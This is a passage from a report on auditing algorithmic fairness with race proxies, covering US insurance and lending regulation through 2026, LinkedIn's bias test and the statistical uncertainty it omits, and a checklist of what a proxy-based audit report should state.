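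Colorado had not adopted any testing rule by mid-2026. Its separate governance rules do apply, and the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Notice of Adoption* confirms that they were extended from life insurance to car and health insurance. The extension took effect on 15 October 2025, according to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025). The rules require insurers to describe quantitative testing in their annual reports, but the Division's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* addressed life insurers' questions about how to comply without a testing standard. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that the state reissued the bulletin on 10 June 2026. The reissued version waives the testing description for all three types of insurance until the state adopts testing rules.

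Under its Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, dated 11 July 2024, the New York State Department of Financial Services expects insurers to analyse outside data and AI systems for unlawful discrimination in underwriting and pricing, according to Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024). Xin and colleagues add that the department encourages quantitative assessments but doesn't expect insurers to collect more data on protected groups. Insurers may infer membership using "accepted statistical methodologies". The letter doesn't mandate a method, so an insurer could submit either a sensitivity analysis or a single estimate based on BISG labels.

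### Fair lending after the 2026 rule

After the Ally case, federal regulators used proxies in further car-loan cases against Honda, Fifth Third Bank and Toyota, the last in 2016. The legal basis for such cases has since narrowed. On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a final rule, effective 21 July, that removes the "effects test", or disparate impact, from Regulation B. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not agree with the agency's reading of the law. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* places the rule among wider moves by the Trump administration to curb fair-lending supervision. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* argues that the rule guts the agency's enforcement.

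Under the amended regulation, a disparity in error rates is no longer enough to establish discrimination without evidence that the lender treated applicants differently because of their race. The rule's main changes concern which conduct counts as discrimination, and none sets a standard for proxy error. A lender may still want an audit as protection against lawsuits or a later change of policy.

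### How LinkedIn decides

LinkedIn's system calculates a weighted metric and a bootstrap interval for each racial group, and treats intervals that don't overlap as evidence of a disparity. This rule is stricter than checking whether an interval for the difference between groups excludes zero. If two independent estimates each have a standard error of 2.5 points, their 95% intervals separate only when the estimates differ by about 9.8 points, whereas a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once they differ by about 6.9 points.

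In one test, Osoba and colleagues compared the quality of recommendations received by members of six groups. All the intervals overlapped at the 96% level, so the system fell into the company's low-bias category. The intervals cover only sampling error, and the researchers list uncertainty in the BISG probabilities as future work. They also warn that measured disparities shrink towards zero when the data include members whose names and addresses are poor predictors of their race. A low-bias result therefore needs a figure for how much proxy error could conceal a disparity.

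LinkedIn may already have the means to estimate one. Its privacy system keeps race data and model results with separate teams and uses encryption to compute weighted sums across them. The average proxy error in a cell is also a weighted sum, so the same calculation could in principle estimate $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ among the members who reported their race. So far, the company has used self-reported race to compare versions of BISG. Adding first names did not meaningfully improve the estimates, and leaving out location made them worse for smaller groups.

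### What a report should state

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) gives reasons to publish more than a disparity. The study compared methods for making models fairer on US census data. One method, which sets separate cut points for each group to equalise error rates, often narrowed a gap between races or sexes. But it reduced accuracy by 13.3 points both overall and in the worst-off subgroup, so reporting only the gap would have hidden the loss of accuracy.

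Hiding group labels during training changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons, which looks alarming until one sees that rerunning the audit with complete labels changed it in 53.8%. The reruns also drew different people, so they measure more than the algorithm's randomness, but a reader still needs the second number to interpret the first. An audit that relies on a proxy should state:

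- the metric, its denominator and the tolerance, and when the auditor fixed them
- the proxy, whether the audit used probabilities or labels, and whom it left out
- each group's own error rate and estimated size, as well as the disparity
- the assumed ranges for $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$, the reasons for them, and the source of any outside value of $p$
- the plausible-mean and sensitivity intervals for the disparity, including results for a narrower and a wider range
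- the errors that would overturn the finding or, for a clean result, conceal a disparity larger than the tolerance
- the size of any self-reported sample, how the auditor chose it, and its response rates and average proxy errors in each cell
- problems that the intervals leave out, such as missed diagnoses
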